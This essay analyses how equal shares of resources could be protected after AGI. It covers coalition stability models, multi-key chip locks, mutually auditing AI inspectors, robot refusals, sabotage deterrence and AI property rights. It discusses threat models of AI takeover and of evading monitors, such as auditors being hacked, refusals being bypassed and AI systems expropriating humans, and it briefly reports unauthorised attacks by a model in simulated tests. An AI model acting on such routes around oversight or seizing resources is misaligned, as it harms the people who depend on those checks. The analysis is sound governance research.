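The model's enforcer depends on the cooperation that it protects. An AI enforcer with its own factories and power stations would lose little if everyone else stopped cooperating, so the threat of losing their cooperation would no longer keep it honest or give it a reason to punish anybody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat stopping enforcers from robbing people as a similar incentive problem, but do not model it separately. Their result therefore supports hiring a powerful enforcer only while it still needs its employers. A coalition could hire a specialised AI police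 force on these terms if the members kept control of its supplies and were together strong enough to stop it from taking them.

### When extra force pays too well

Members of a coalition have to stay roughly balanced between fights, and whether they can depends on how steeply force pays off. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studies contestants who divide their resources between production and fighting, with nobody above them. The share that the first of two contestants wins is

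*p* = *F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are their fighting efforts and *m* is the "decisiveness parameter". Hirshleifer finds that anarchy, in this sense of a balance without a ruler, lasts only if *m* is below 1 and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

Suppose one contestant has twice the resources of the other and both spend the same fraction on fighting. If *m* = 0.5, the stronger side wins about 1.4 times as much as the weaker. After another round the ratio is about 1.2, so the two move towards equality. If *m* = 1.5, the ratio goes from 2 to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10.4, and one side soon owns nearly everything. Even when a balance lasts, fighting can use up a large share of resources. Two equal contestants each spend a fraction *m*/(2 − *m*) of their resources on fighting, which is a third at *m* = 0.5 and 82% at *m* = 0.9.

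Steep returns to force hurt a coalition less than they hurt contestants who fight alone. Suppose ten blocs each hold a tenth of the resources, and one has a fighting strength of 10 while the others have 2 each. The table gives the strong bloc's chance of winning, taking *p* as a probability.

| Blocs that join against it | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 82% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 42% | 27% |
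| 9 | 36% | 15% |

With the costs of war assumed earlier, a bloc that holds a tenth of the resources will fight for everything only if its chance of winning is above 30%. At *m* = 1, the strong bloc would attack even if all nine others united against it. At *m* = 3, seven are enough to deter it. A higher *m* helps whichever side is stronger, so it makes a full coalition much harder to beat but a coalition that only a few join less of a deterrent. If the strong bloc had a strength of 20, all nine together couldn't deter it at either value. The section "How far ahead one actor could get" discusses how large such leads might be.

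### Why three of four would rob the fourth

A coalition strong enough to defeat anyone who breaks the rules can also rob someone who has followed them. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) worked out which coalitions would not do this. In their model, any group with more than half the total force can permanently dispossess the rest. The winners divide everything in proportion to their strength, and nobody can make a binding promise.

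If members' strengths are nearly but not exactly equal, a group of two doesn't last, because the slightly stronger member has more than half of the force and takes everything. In a group of three, two members could rob the third, but the weaker of the two knows it would be robbed next and refuses, so the group lasts.

A group of four is unstable because any three members have a majority and a group of three is stable, so the three can rob the fourth without fearing one another. Groups of five and six collapse to three in the same way, since the three strongest of six nearly equal members have slightly more than half of the force. A group of seven is stable. Robbing anyone would take at least four members, and the remaining group of four, five or six would then collapse, so the members who expect to lose in the next round refuse to join. By the same reasoning, the next stable sizes are 15,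 31 and so on.

The other three members rob the strongest of the four, because each gets a larger share when its partners are weaker. This would help an equal-share coalition if the strongest member were the most likely to break the rule, but the three would rob it whether or not it had, and they would keep what they took. If the United Nations' 193 member states were nearly equal in strength, 127 of them could take the resources of the other 66 and then stop.

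Founders who wanted seven members would also have to keep the number at seven, because an eighth would be in danger as soon as it joined. If one of three members outgrew the other two combined, it could take everything, so the coalition would need something like the growth cap in *AI 2040*. In *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*, Yao finds that when members can buy one another's support, a ruling coalition resists splitting only if every pair of member groups has similar power relative to the autocrat.

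The result assumes that blocs lose nothing by robbing others. With four equal blocs, dispossessing one raises each of the other three from a quarter of world output to a third. At *d* = 0.9, this gain is worth about 0.83 of a year's world output to each of them. If each lost 2 years' world output by fighting, as in the earlier sums, the three would leave the fourth alone. Better defences also help. If it took two-thirds of all force to dispossess anyone, the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. The danger is greatest where AI lets the winners seize shares with little loss, for instance if three members could quietly change the fourth's entries in the register and turn off its defences.

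### Locks with several keys

Some designs would make computing power depend on the consent of several coalition members, so that they could stop anyone who breaks the agreement without raising an army. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a version of this to protect an AGI company with shareholders around the world. If the company's home government broke its promises, an agreed number of keyholders could remotely disable critical AI hardware. Other countries could also seize any data centres on their own territory.

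The lock detects nothing, so the keyholders need inspectors or spies to tell them when to use it. They also have to decide how many keys it should require. Suppose there are seven keyholders, each with an independent 10% chance of secretly working for a would-be usurper.

| Keys needed to disable hardware | Chance that traitors can disable an innocent party's hardware | Chance that traitors can keep the usurper's running |
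|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |

A simple majority balances the two dangers. But a usurper could cut its data centres off from outside signals to block shutdown orders. Designers could instead make chips stop unless enough keyholders renewed their permission every few days. The usurper would then have to remove the lock or manufacture chips without one. A country that makes its own chips is best placed to do that.

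Bostrom's broader idea is to let people all over the world buy shares in the company, so that powerful people everywhere have a personal reason to defend its property rights. This would be a check on confiscation, but it would protect what people already own. Bostrom guesses that the Gini coefficient of world share ownership, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything, may be about 0.90 to 0.92. He says a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would be more unequal, at about 0.96. The people who own most of the stock would have reason to oppose an equal split.

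### Inspectors who inspect each other

Data centres are easier to find than secret laboratories because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Checking what runs inside them is harder, and rivals won't want each other's inspectors reading their software. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, discuss a possible solution for other dangerous technologies. A network of automatic monitors would watch everything but reveal nothing to humans unless the evidence met criteria everybody had agreed on in advance.

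An early experiment in this direction failed for political reasons. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a program called Thinthread that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. A treaty on data centres would need to stop members from dropping such protections when they are frightened.

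*Rapid fire governance*, an online essay about upgrading democracy, applies the idea to AI development. AI auditors would inspect the data and methods that companies use to train new systems, and would forget everything they had seen if they found nothing wrong. The auditors also need auditing, so the essay proposes starting a chain of trust now, while humans still build AI and can blow the whistle. Several companies' systems would then check one another, so that a hidden flaw in one wouldn't be enough to fool everyone.

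Suppose three auditors each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. All three would be corrupt only 0.1% of the time, so there would almost always be an honest one to raise the alarm. But there is a 27% chance that at least one is corrupt and could raise a false alarm, so members would have to decide in advance what to do when the auditors disagree. A usurper who can't corrupt the auditors may still try to confuse them. As with watchmen of several designs, shared training methods would weaken the protection, and one company's systems might also persuade or hack another's.

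Inspectors also can't stop violations themselves. If a member expels them, the other members know something is wrong but still have to act. Chips hidden before inspections began are another gap, which would be dangerous but slow-growing at the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5%.

### Machines that refuse, and machines that advise

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and developers could also train AI systems to refuse them. *Rapid fire governance* proposes making it unconstitutional to build AI at or above human level that doesn't respect the Constitution as the courts interpret it. The same idea could protect equal shares if AI systems refused to help anyone take another person's registered share, whoever gave the order.

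Here the system that receives the order detects the breach and refuses to carry the order out. The design's main attraction is that a robot soldier only has to refuse, whereas a night watchman has to be stronger than everyone else. If every robot soldier refused, ordinary people would regain some of the protection they used to get from human soldiers' consciences.

A would-be usurper could get around these refusals by dividing a seizure into steps that each look lawful, taking over the courts that decide what is lawful, retraining the robots, or having a loyal company make some that obey him. One obedient army might be enough, so nearly every powerful system has to refuse, and other parties have to be able to check that it would. GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulated tests are also a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

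People who want to stop a usurper also need to understand what he is doing. By default, the executive branch gains the most from AI because it has most of a government's staff and will automate their work. *Rapid fire governance* therefore proposes giving every member of the US Congress access to AI as strong as the executive's best, and giving Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive has. Congress's AI inspectors could read the outputs and reasoning of the executive's AI agents minute by minute. If they found something unconstitutional, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing power.

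This design clearly separates detection from action, and action is its weak point. Cutting off payments stops a president only if the people who run the data centres obey Congress. If he controls the buildings and has loyal robots to guard them, he can stop paying the bills and keep using the computers. A majority of Congress may also belong to his party and prefer not to investigate.

The essay would also help citizens by guaranteeing each person a non-transferable allowance of computing power. It recommends keeping open-source AI, which citizens could inspect, weaker than the best closed systems so that nobody can use it to build weapons of mass destruction. These proposals are in tension, because a citizen with plenty of computing power but a deliberately weaker model may understand a budget well and still miss a deception planned by a superintelligence. In that case, equal allowances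 of computing power wouldn't give people equal influence.

### The threat of sabotage

Rival governments may not want to rely on locks, inspectors or one another's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try.

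Intelligence agencies detect the project, and any rival able to reach it can sabotage it without a vote or a common army. Sabotage could also reduce Fearon's commitment problem, because a bloc about to fall behind could delay the leader's project with much less loss than it would suffer in a war, though it might have to repeat the sabotage every year.

The threat weakens as a project becomes harder to see or hit. A leader could spread its training across many sites, put its computers underground, or make its next advance through better software on a modest number of chips. Rivals could also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Even so, bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could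 start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Sabotage protects a balance between the states that can carry it out. Two superpowers could spend centuries keeping each other from dominating while agreeing to divide the stars between themselves. To protect equal shares, they would have to sabotage projects that threatened third parties' shares as well as their own, and small countries could not force them to.

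### Keeping the liberal institutions

Salib and Simon Goldstein argue instead in *Liberalism Forever* that the world already has a good system for shared enforcement and should adapt it rather than invent a new one. They note that a well-known argument for permanent lock-in assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all work against one. If AGI emerges in liberal democracies, they see no obvious path to a dominant institution, and no reason why people in a plural society would agree to create one.

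Salib and Goldstein also answer the worry that rulers will ignore people whose work they don't need. In selectorate theory, a leader keeps power by satisfying the group whose support he needs. An autocrat can win over a small group with private gifts, but a democratic leader needs millions of supporters and can win them more cheaply with things that benefit everyone. If a single private company owned all AI labour, a majority of voters could tax or expropriate it and share the proceeds. Salib and Goldstein think this would be stable as long as a small minority produced most of the wealth, since the majority would always gain from it.

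On their account, democracy is also a way for the rich to make a promise that lasts. People who threaten a revolution may win a generous welfare system, but the rich can withdraw it once the threat has passed. Giving people votes makes the concession harder to take back. One objection is that loyal machines could end the threat of revolution for good. They reply that new technology might instead give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, so leaders might have more reason to fear their citizens than they do today.

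These are good reasons to keep elections and courts, but most of them assume that the strongest party will obey the result. The United States could break up Standard Oil because the company had no army. An AI company or a president with the best robot army might lose a vote or a court case and ignore the result. No dominant institution has ever existed, but every ruler so far has needed millions of people to work and fight for him.

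Salib and Goldstein also don't want equal shares of space. They argue that if space were divided into billions of tiny claims, buying enough of them to do anything useful would be expensive, and single owners could hold out for more money. They prefer medium-sized property rights, even if whoever arrives first gets them, and expect trade to move resources to those who can use them best. Trade does this, but only for people who have something to offer in return. Democracies could still tax the owners and pay everyone a guaranteed minimum, which may be the strongest guarantee their argument supports well.

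### Spreading the means of attack

*All Watched Over* recommends that nobody have a monopoly on intelligence, which would make it hard for anyone to take everyone's shares. But distributing superintelligence would also give more people the means to attack, and the cheap weapons that would make leaders respect citizens would work just as well against a neighbour.

Attack tools tend to spread from experts to everyone else. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, which was at first one of the most sophisticated pieces of malware in the world. Once people understood how it worked, attackers who could never have built it reused its methods.

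Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe in any given year, and defences stop 99.99% of attempts. If all eight billion people have the means to try, there are 8,000 attempts a year, and 0.8 of them succeed on average. If only 200 governments have the means, and each is as likely to try as a single person, there is one attempt every 5,000 years on average. But governments aren't individuals, and they have killed far more people than lone attackers have. Defences might also improve much faster than weapons. Still, a society that relied on everyone being armed would need defences that almost never failed.

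The designs above could partly separate the two kinds of power. Citizens can have excellent advisers that refuse to design a virus, and keyholders can veto other people's use of computing power without having much of it themselves. But an adviser good enough to expose a hidden plot also knows a lot about how to carry one out. A coalition that wants to share power widely and remain safe will therefore have to watch its members closely, which makes it more like a government.

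### When the coalition becomes the ruler

Peterson and colleagues oppose central control and propose a "mutually-watching system of watchers" that would respond physically to any watcher that malfunctioned. They say the complete system would have "an effective monopoly of force". No person or government would be in charge of it, but someone who broke its rules would be no more able to resist it than to resist a single ruler.

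Whether such a system is a singleton in Bostrom's sense depends on what it can decide. An alliance that can only apply one fixed rule, using forces its members still own, is a singleton at most on that one subject. It comes much closer to being a full singleton if it can write new rules, tax its members and keep them from leaving. A useful test is whether a few members could withdraw and still defend themselves if they thought the rest had turned against the agreement.

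Pooling forces can fail this test and also make robbery easier. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, seven nearly equal armies are stable because slight differences in strength would lead any smaller group that could overpower the rest to turn on its own members afterward. If the seven merge their armies into one AI system and give each member one vote, their strengths become exactly equal. Neither of two members can outvote the other, so a pair is stable, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Four of the seven can then vote to take the other three's shares without fearing that they will be robbed next.

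People outside a coalition may see it as a single ruler long before its members do. *Rapid fire governance* suggests that free countries cover the Moon with solar panels, which it says would capture about 10,000 times as much energy as any nation could produce on Earth. It calls this a possible "decisive high ground for the free world" and proposes that the countries holding it promise to share the wealth with everyone, including would-be dictators. Even if those countries checked one another well, the rest of the world would depend on their promise, much as Fearon's weaker states depended on what a stronger neighbour would want in the future.

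## Equal shares that nobody has to enforce

If a group of free countries took control of the Moon, no higher authority could make them share its energy. An equal-share baseline could still hold if it were self-enforcing.

### When everyone has plenty

Great wealth might leave parties with less reason to fight over shares. In AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler considers a thousandfold growth in total resources. A party that starts with half of everything becomes 1,000 times as rich if it keeps half, and 1,800 times as rich if it seizes 90%. Drexler thinks the difference looks small from today's standpoint, and that starting a war over it could lose the thousandfold gain as well. If resources grew by only half, the same party would become 1.5 times as rich by sharing and 2.7 times as rich by seizing 90%, so it would have much more reason to fight.

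A formula makes the argument more exact. Let the value of holding *x* be *x*/(*x* + *k*). This value rises with *x* but never reaches 1, and *k* is the amount that gives half of the greatest possible value. Suppose two parties share total resources *R*, the loser of a war gets nothing, and fighting costs nothing. Half of the resources is then worth *R*/(*R* + 2*k*), and all of them are worth *R*/(*R* + *k*). A party with a chance *p* of winning does better by attacking only if

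*p* > (*R* + *k*)/(*R* + 2*k*)

| Total resources | Value of half | Value of everything | Attacking pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 0.333 | 0.500 | 66.7% |
| 10*k* | 0.833 | 0.909 | 91.7% |
| 100*k* | 0.980 | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| 1,000*k* | 0.998 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

If a party valued each additional unit of resources as much as the one before, as in the earlier calculations about two blocs, the threshold in this costless war would be 50% no matter how rich the two parties were.

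The protection depends on wealth per claimant. If 1,000 parties shared 1,000*k*, each would hold *k*, and a party would gain by attacking all the others whenever its chance of beating them was above about 50%. A world could become a thousand times richer and still lose the protection if the number of claimants also grew a thousandfold. Copying digital people would make that easy.

Rich democracies may already work this way. *Democracy as an equilibrium*, by the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2005), models parties that propose ways to redistribute income and, after an election, decide whether to accept the result or fight for a dictatorship. He finds that democracy lasts in developed societies because everyone has too much to lose by turning against it, and that these societies can redistribute more income than poor ones without endangering it. Boix and Stokes, in *Endogenous Democratization*,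 explain that a would-be dictator gains less in a wealthy country than in a poor one from having all the income instead of part of it, and that a wealthy country would recover more slowly from the destruction caused by the fight.

The historical record fits this fairly well. Between 1950 and 1999, a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars) had about a 9% chance of collapsing in any given year. No democracy collapsed above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976, although Thailand's coups of 2006 and 2014 may be later exceptions. But a dictator in these rich countries would have needed their workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so wealth may not be what protected democracy there. In Przeworski's model, a party will also fight if others redistribute too much, and no rich democracy comes close to equal incomes.

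Losers also accept elections peacefully because they expect to win some later ones. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* makes this argument by comparing elections to repeated coin tosses. Suppose the winner of each year's toss gets 75% of that year's output. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a party that loses today can expect 4.75 in total. If today's winner could cancel every later toss, as AGI might allow, the loser would get 2.5. War was worth 3 to each of two evenly matched blocs in the earlier sums, so the loser would accept defeat if the tosses continued but fight if the winner could cancel them.

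Abundance helps to keep the peace, but it doesn't favour equality. Suppose total resources are 1,000*k* and one party holds 90% of them. The other party gets 99.0% of the greatest possible value from its tenth, so it would gain by fighting only if its chance of winning were above 99.1%. Whatever division existed when the wealth arrived would probably last, equal or not. Boix and Stokes raise a similar issue about governments. If wealth keeps democracies going but doesn't turn dictatorships into democracies, it matters a great deal which of the two a country starts with.

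### Where abundance fails

Some goals can always use more resources. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist can use every galaxy, and so can an AI system that values finding prime numbers above everything else, an example from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*. For parties with goals like these, the threshold stays at 50%.

The argument also weakens if each doubling of wealth is worth the same. By that measure, raising one's share from 50% to 90% is worth as much in a rich world as in a poor one. Drexler concedes this in a footnote and relies instead on how people feel. He thinks most would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. Even under the doubling measure, growth discourages risky attacks. If a failed attack sent a party back to what it had before the growth, it would need a 92% chance of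 success to justify attacking if its wealth had grown a thousandfold, but only a 41% chance if it had grown by half. But growth would not reduce the incentive to attack for someone who was sure of winning.

Rank stays scarce however rich everyone is. Suppose each party also cares about its share of the total, so that owning everything adds a tenth as much value as satisfying all its other wants. At 1,000*k*, the threshold then falls from 99.9% to about 95%, which was the stronger bloc's chance of winning in the earlier calculations. If owning everything adds as much value as satisfying all its other wants, the threshold falls to 75%. Drexler hopes that people will mind differences in wealth less when everybody lives well, but he doesn't extend that hope to the desire for power over others, which he calls "problematic".

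Parties can also still fear each other when resources are abundant, because a rich party that is attacked could lose everything. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time. At 1,000*k*, a party that thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other is about to strike does better by striking first, even though both would prefer peace. Drexler believes defences could solve this by keeping a poorer party safe from a much richer one, but he leaves the argument for that to later work.

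No threshold below 100% deters a party that is certain to win. At 1,000*k*, taking everything would gain it only about a thousandth of the greatest possible value, so slight damage from the fighting or a mild dislike of robbing people would stop it. But a mild taste for dominance would make it attack, so the equal split would depend on the strongest party's character.

### Property as a habit worth keeping

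A strong party might also respect other people's shares because it relies on the same rules to protect its own. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes this argument about AI systems. He proposes letting them earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose if the property system breaks down.

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, something people settle on because each expects the others to. All the wealth in Alaska, apart from federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear that their property would be taken next, and would stop working and investing. His historical example is the Bolsheviks' seizure of factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. In Filan's interview *Guive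 Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures can't account for the whole decline.

In Assadi's account, people could live off their property without working, and AI systems would leave them alone because robbing one group of owners would make every other owner nervous. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that AI systems could draw an obvious line, respecting the claims of everyone who produces something and ignoring the claims of people, who would produce nothing.

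Assadi replies that most AI systems would expect to end up on the wrong side of that line. Newer models would eventually make them obsolete, and by then they would own property too, so a rule that the useless lose everything would be bad for them. Filan then supposes that the best systems do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete. If they robbed the humans, the weaker systems doing the other 40% might go on strike. But the best systems could also take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own data centres first. Filan isn't sure they could, since the owners of valuable computers have reason to protect them well.

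The fear of obsolescence would also fade if AI progress ended, as Filan thinks it might once engineers found the best possible designs. Assadi suggests that changing tastes would still make some systems useless, but changing tastes seem a weak foundation for a guarantee meant to last millions of years.

American history gives the objection some support. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and many had taken up modern farming, but the government forced them off their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake, because other tribes then took American offers less seriously. But settlers stayed confident in their own land deeds, because they could see that the government had drawn a line between citizens and Native Americans. AI systems might just as easily draw a line between themselves and people, especially if they could inspect one another's training and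 so trust one another more than they trusted humans.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system quickly becomes stronger than the rest of the world, because that system would have nobody to reassure. The argument is also weaker if a very powerful society of AI systems meets humanity suddenly, as British settlers met the Tasmanians, whom they nearly wiped out. He expects AI systems to join human institutions gradually, which would give them time to grow dependent on human property law.

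If he is right, AI systems would protect the property that people already hold, however unequally. They would protect an equal allotment of stars only if it had become ordinary property, with buyers, lenders and heirs relying on it, before anyone was strong enough to ignore it. Promises of future payments seem to get less protection. For example, Alaska's governor halved the dividend the state pays its residents, though nobody has taken their houses.

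### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have property, along with the right to make contracts and to sue, but they rely on trade rather than on a norm. In their model, humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get less than they would have from peace.

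A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner would control the courts. But the two sides can make small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, and an ordinary court can enforce these. If a deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Both sides then do better by trading than by attacking, as long as neither expects the trade to end.

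Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean the two sides needed more deals. That is true only if the discount from one deal to the next is slight. With a deal every day and a discount of 5% a year, all future deals together are worth about 21,000 today, and peace is the better choice. With one deal a week, they are worth about 3,000, and continuing the weekly deals for longer would never raise that to 5,000. Peace in the model therefore depends on trade that is frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize, and AGI would increase what there was to seize.

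It also needs people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think human work may stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300, since her half hour is worth $500. An AI system might likewise hire people to repair its computers, even if it could do the repairs better itself, provided that its scarcest resource is something people don't use up, such as computer chips. If that resource were energy, which people use up by living, the AI system would do better to seize the power stations and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

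Equal shares would give people something to trade even if nobody wanted their work. But an owner can sell a star only once, and trade in resources ends when everything has gone to whoever values it most. Owners who leased out their stars could keep trading indefinitely, but the tenants would then hold the stars and might stop paying rent.

### Promises made in advance

Before anyone knows which AI companies will succeed, the companies could also promise to share their profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies commit to giving away a large part of any profits so great that only an economy-changing breakthrough could produce them. If a clause asked for half of all profits above 1% of world output, a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would owe 4.5% of world output.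 At today's output, that is about $600 a year for every person alive.

Signing the clause early costs a company little, because a company with a 5% chance of earning the windfall gives up, on average, a twentieth of what the winner will have to pay. Once a company has won, it owes the whole amount, and it may then be rich enough to change the law or ignore it. No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause.

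OpenAI made a similar promise. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything beyond the caps was to go to its nonprofit parent. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, guesses that OpenAI meant to repay investors with a small part of the money and distribute the rest as a basic income. He thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could get. Around Christmas 2024, OpenAI announced plans to change the arrangement. Alexander quotes an investor who said there was talk of a more traditional structure "so we're not capped on our upside".

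OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. The change removed the caps. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the new terms are worse for the nonprofit depends on how much the company is worth. Suppose the caps had entitled investors to $1 trillion in all, and leave aside the right to extra shares. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the caps and would now have $260 billion. If the company were worth $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $99 trillion under the caps and would now have $26 trillion. The nonprofit does worse under the new terms if the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion, so the change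 weakened the promise in the case OpenAI had made it for, in which the company captured much of the world's wealth.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It is the newest voluntary commitment, but it doesn't deal with sharing. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and it is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether the signatories will keep it.

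### Guaranteeing a minimum

If the strong won't accept equal shares, they may still agree to a guaranteed minimum. Suppose total resources are 1,000*k* and the stronger party leaves the other 10*k*. By the formula above, it would gain from seizing that 10*k* only if its chance of winning was above 99.999%. The minimum makes even more difference to a party whose wants have no limit. If fighting uses up no resources, such a party attacks whenever its chance of winning exceeds its share of the total, which means above 50% if it holds half and above 99% if it holds 99%.

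A fixed minimum takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. Paying everyone $10,000 a year would cost about $80 trillion, which is most of what the world now produces. If output doubled every year, the payment would cost less than 0.1% of output within ten years. Charlie_Guthmann argues that after superintelligence, even an economy only 1% as efficient as capitalism would give everybody a very good standard of living, so the minimum could still be affordable in a very wasteful economy.

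Inequality could grow very quickly under a guaranteed minimum. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, everyone gets $50,000 a year, and investments grow about a thousandfold annually in the first years. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million by the start of the second year, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next payment. People born centuries later would start even further behind. People living on the minimum also couldn't buy much of what stays scarce. Charlie_Guthmann expects that under extreme inequality he probably couldn't afford to live on Earth, even with nearly unlimited material goods.

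*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* says that in free bargaining each party's gains are typically proportional to what it had at the start, but that this may be acceptable if everybody's wealth is growing enormously. For example, someone who starts with a thousandth of a neighbour's wealth could become a million times richer and still have a thousandth as much as the neighbour.

The strong also get nothing in return for giving others a minimum share, so their promise to do so is harder to believe than a trade. Salib and Goldstein find this problem in a different guarantee, under which people promise not to delete AI systems but go on exploiting them. In their example, people must leave the AI systems more than 1,000 to stop them from rebelling, and must keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better to leave the AI systems alone. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to divide,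 but not with 3,999. Every unit that goes to the AI systems also comes from people, so the AI systems have reason to expect people to take it back later.

The same is true of a minimum that the owners of AI systems pay to everyone else. Without an enforcer, its size is limited by how much trouble the recipients could cause. In the earlier calculation, the bloc with a 5% chance of winning could hold out for a quarter of the world's output. If the stronger side would lose nothing by going to war, the weaker bloc could hold out for only 5%. That is power-weighted bargaining, though if output grew a thousandfold, 5% of it would still be 50 times what the whole world produces now. If the stronger side were also certain to win, the weaker bloc would get only what the other chose to give.

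## How far ahead one actor could get

Whether protecting equal shares would take a dominant enforcer or only a coalition depends on how far ahead the strongest actor can get. People who disagree about the need for a dominant enforcer often disagree first about this factual question.

### Turning months into ratios

Suppose two AI companies each double the amount of work their AI systems can do every *D* months, and one company is *L* months ahead. The leader's systems can then do 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much work as the follower's. If the doubling time is 4 months, a 12-month lead is three doublings, so the leader's systems can do eight times as much work. With a 4-month lead, they can do twice as much.

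| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The ratio stays the same as long as both companies keep the same pace. But AI systems might speed up AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a follower that stayed seven months behind would go from about 30% of the leader's level to less than 1%.

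A lasting difference in growth rates eventually matters more than a head start. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years. After ten years the faster one has doubled ten times and the slower one five times, so the faster one is 32 times as large. After twenty years it is 1,024 times as large.

A lead in measured AI capability doesn't give an equal lead in power. A company whose AI writes software eight times as fast still needs fuel and factories to build and run drones, so it won't automatically have eight times as many. Ratios between test scores may not be meaningful either. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models, but GPT-5 isn't 19% more capable in any useful sense. A small lead in capability could also matter enormously, for example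 if it let one side find a flaw in the software that controls its rival's missiles.

### How a lead could become decisive

Forethought's scenario in which the first AGI project disarms everyone else assumes that AI progress would be very fast, continue for a long time and need little from outside the project. Nobody knows whether any of this is true, and Forethought claims only that the evidence can't rule it out. It thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can take the company over. A group of countries would be harder for outsiders to stop than one country, since it could include every country that makes essential parts for chips, but its members could still restrain one another.

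A country might also get far ahead without attacking anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

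He illustrates the effect with a formula in which *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a single economy, has 40%. By the time the leading bloc has grown tenfold, the rest has grown only two and a half times, so the leader's output has gone from 1.5 times the rest's to 6 times. When the leader has grown about two hundredfold, it has 99% of world output. The rest can at most triple, because by then the formula gives the leader infinite output. Real growth would stop at some physical limit, so the formula is a guide only to the direction of change.

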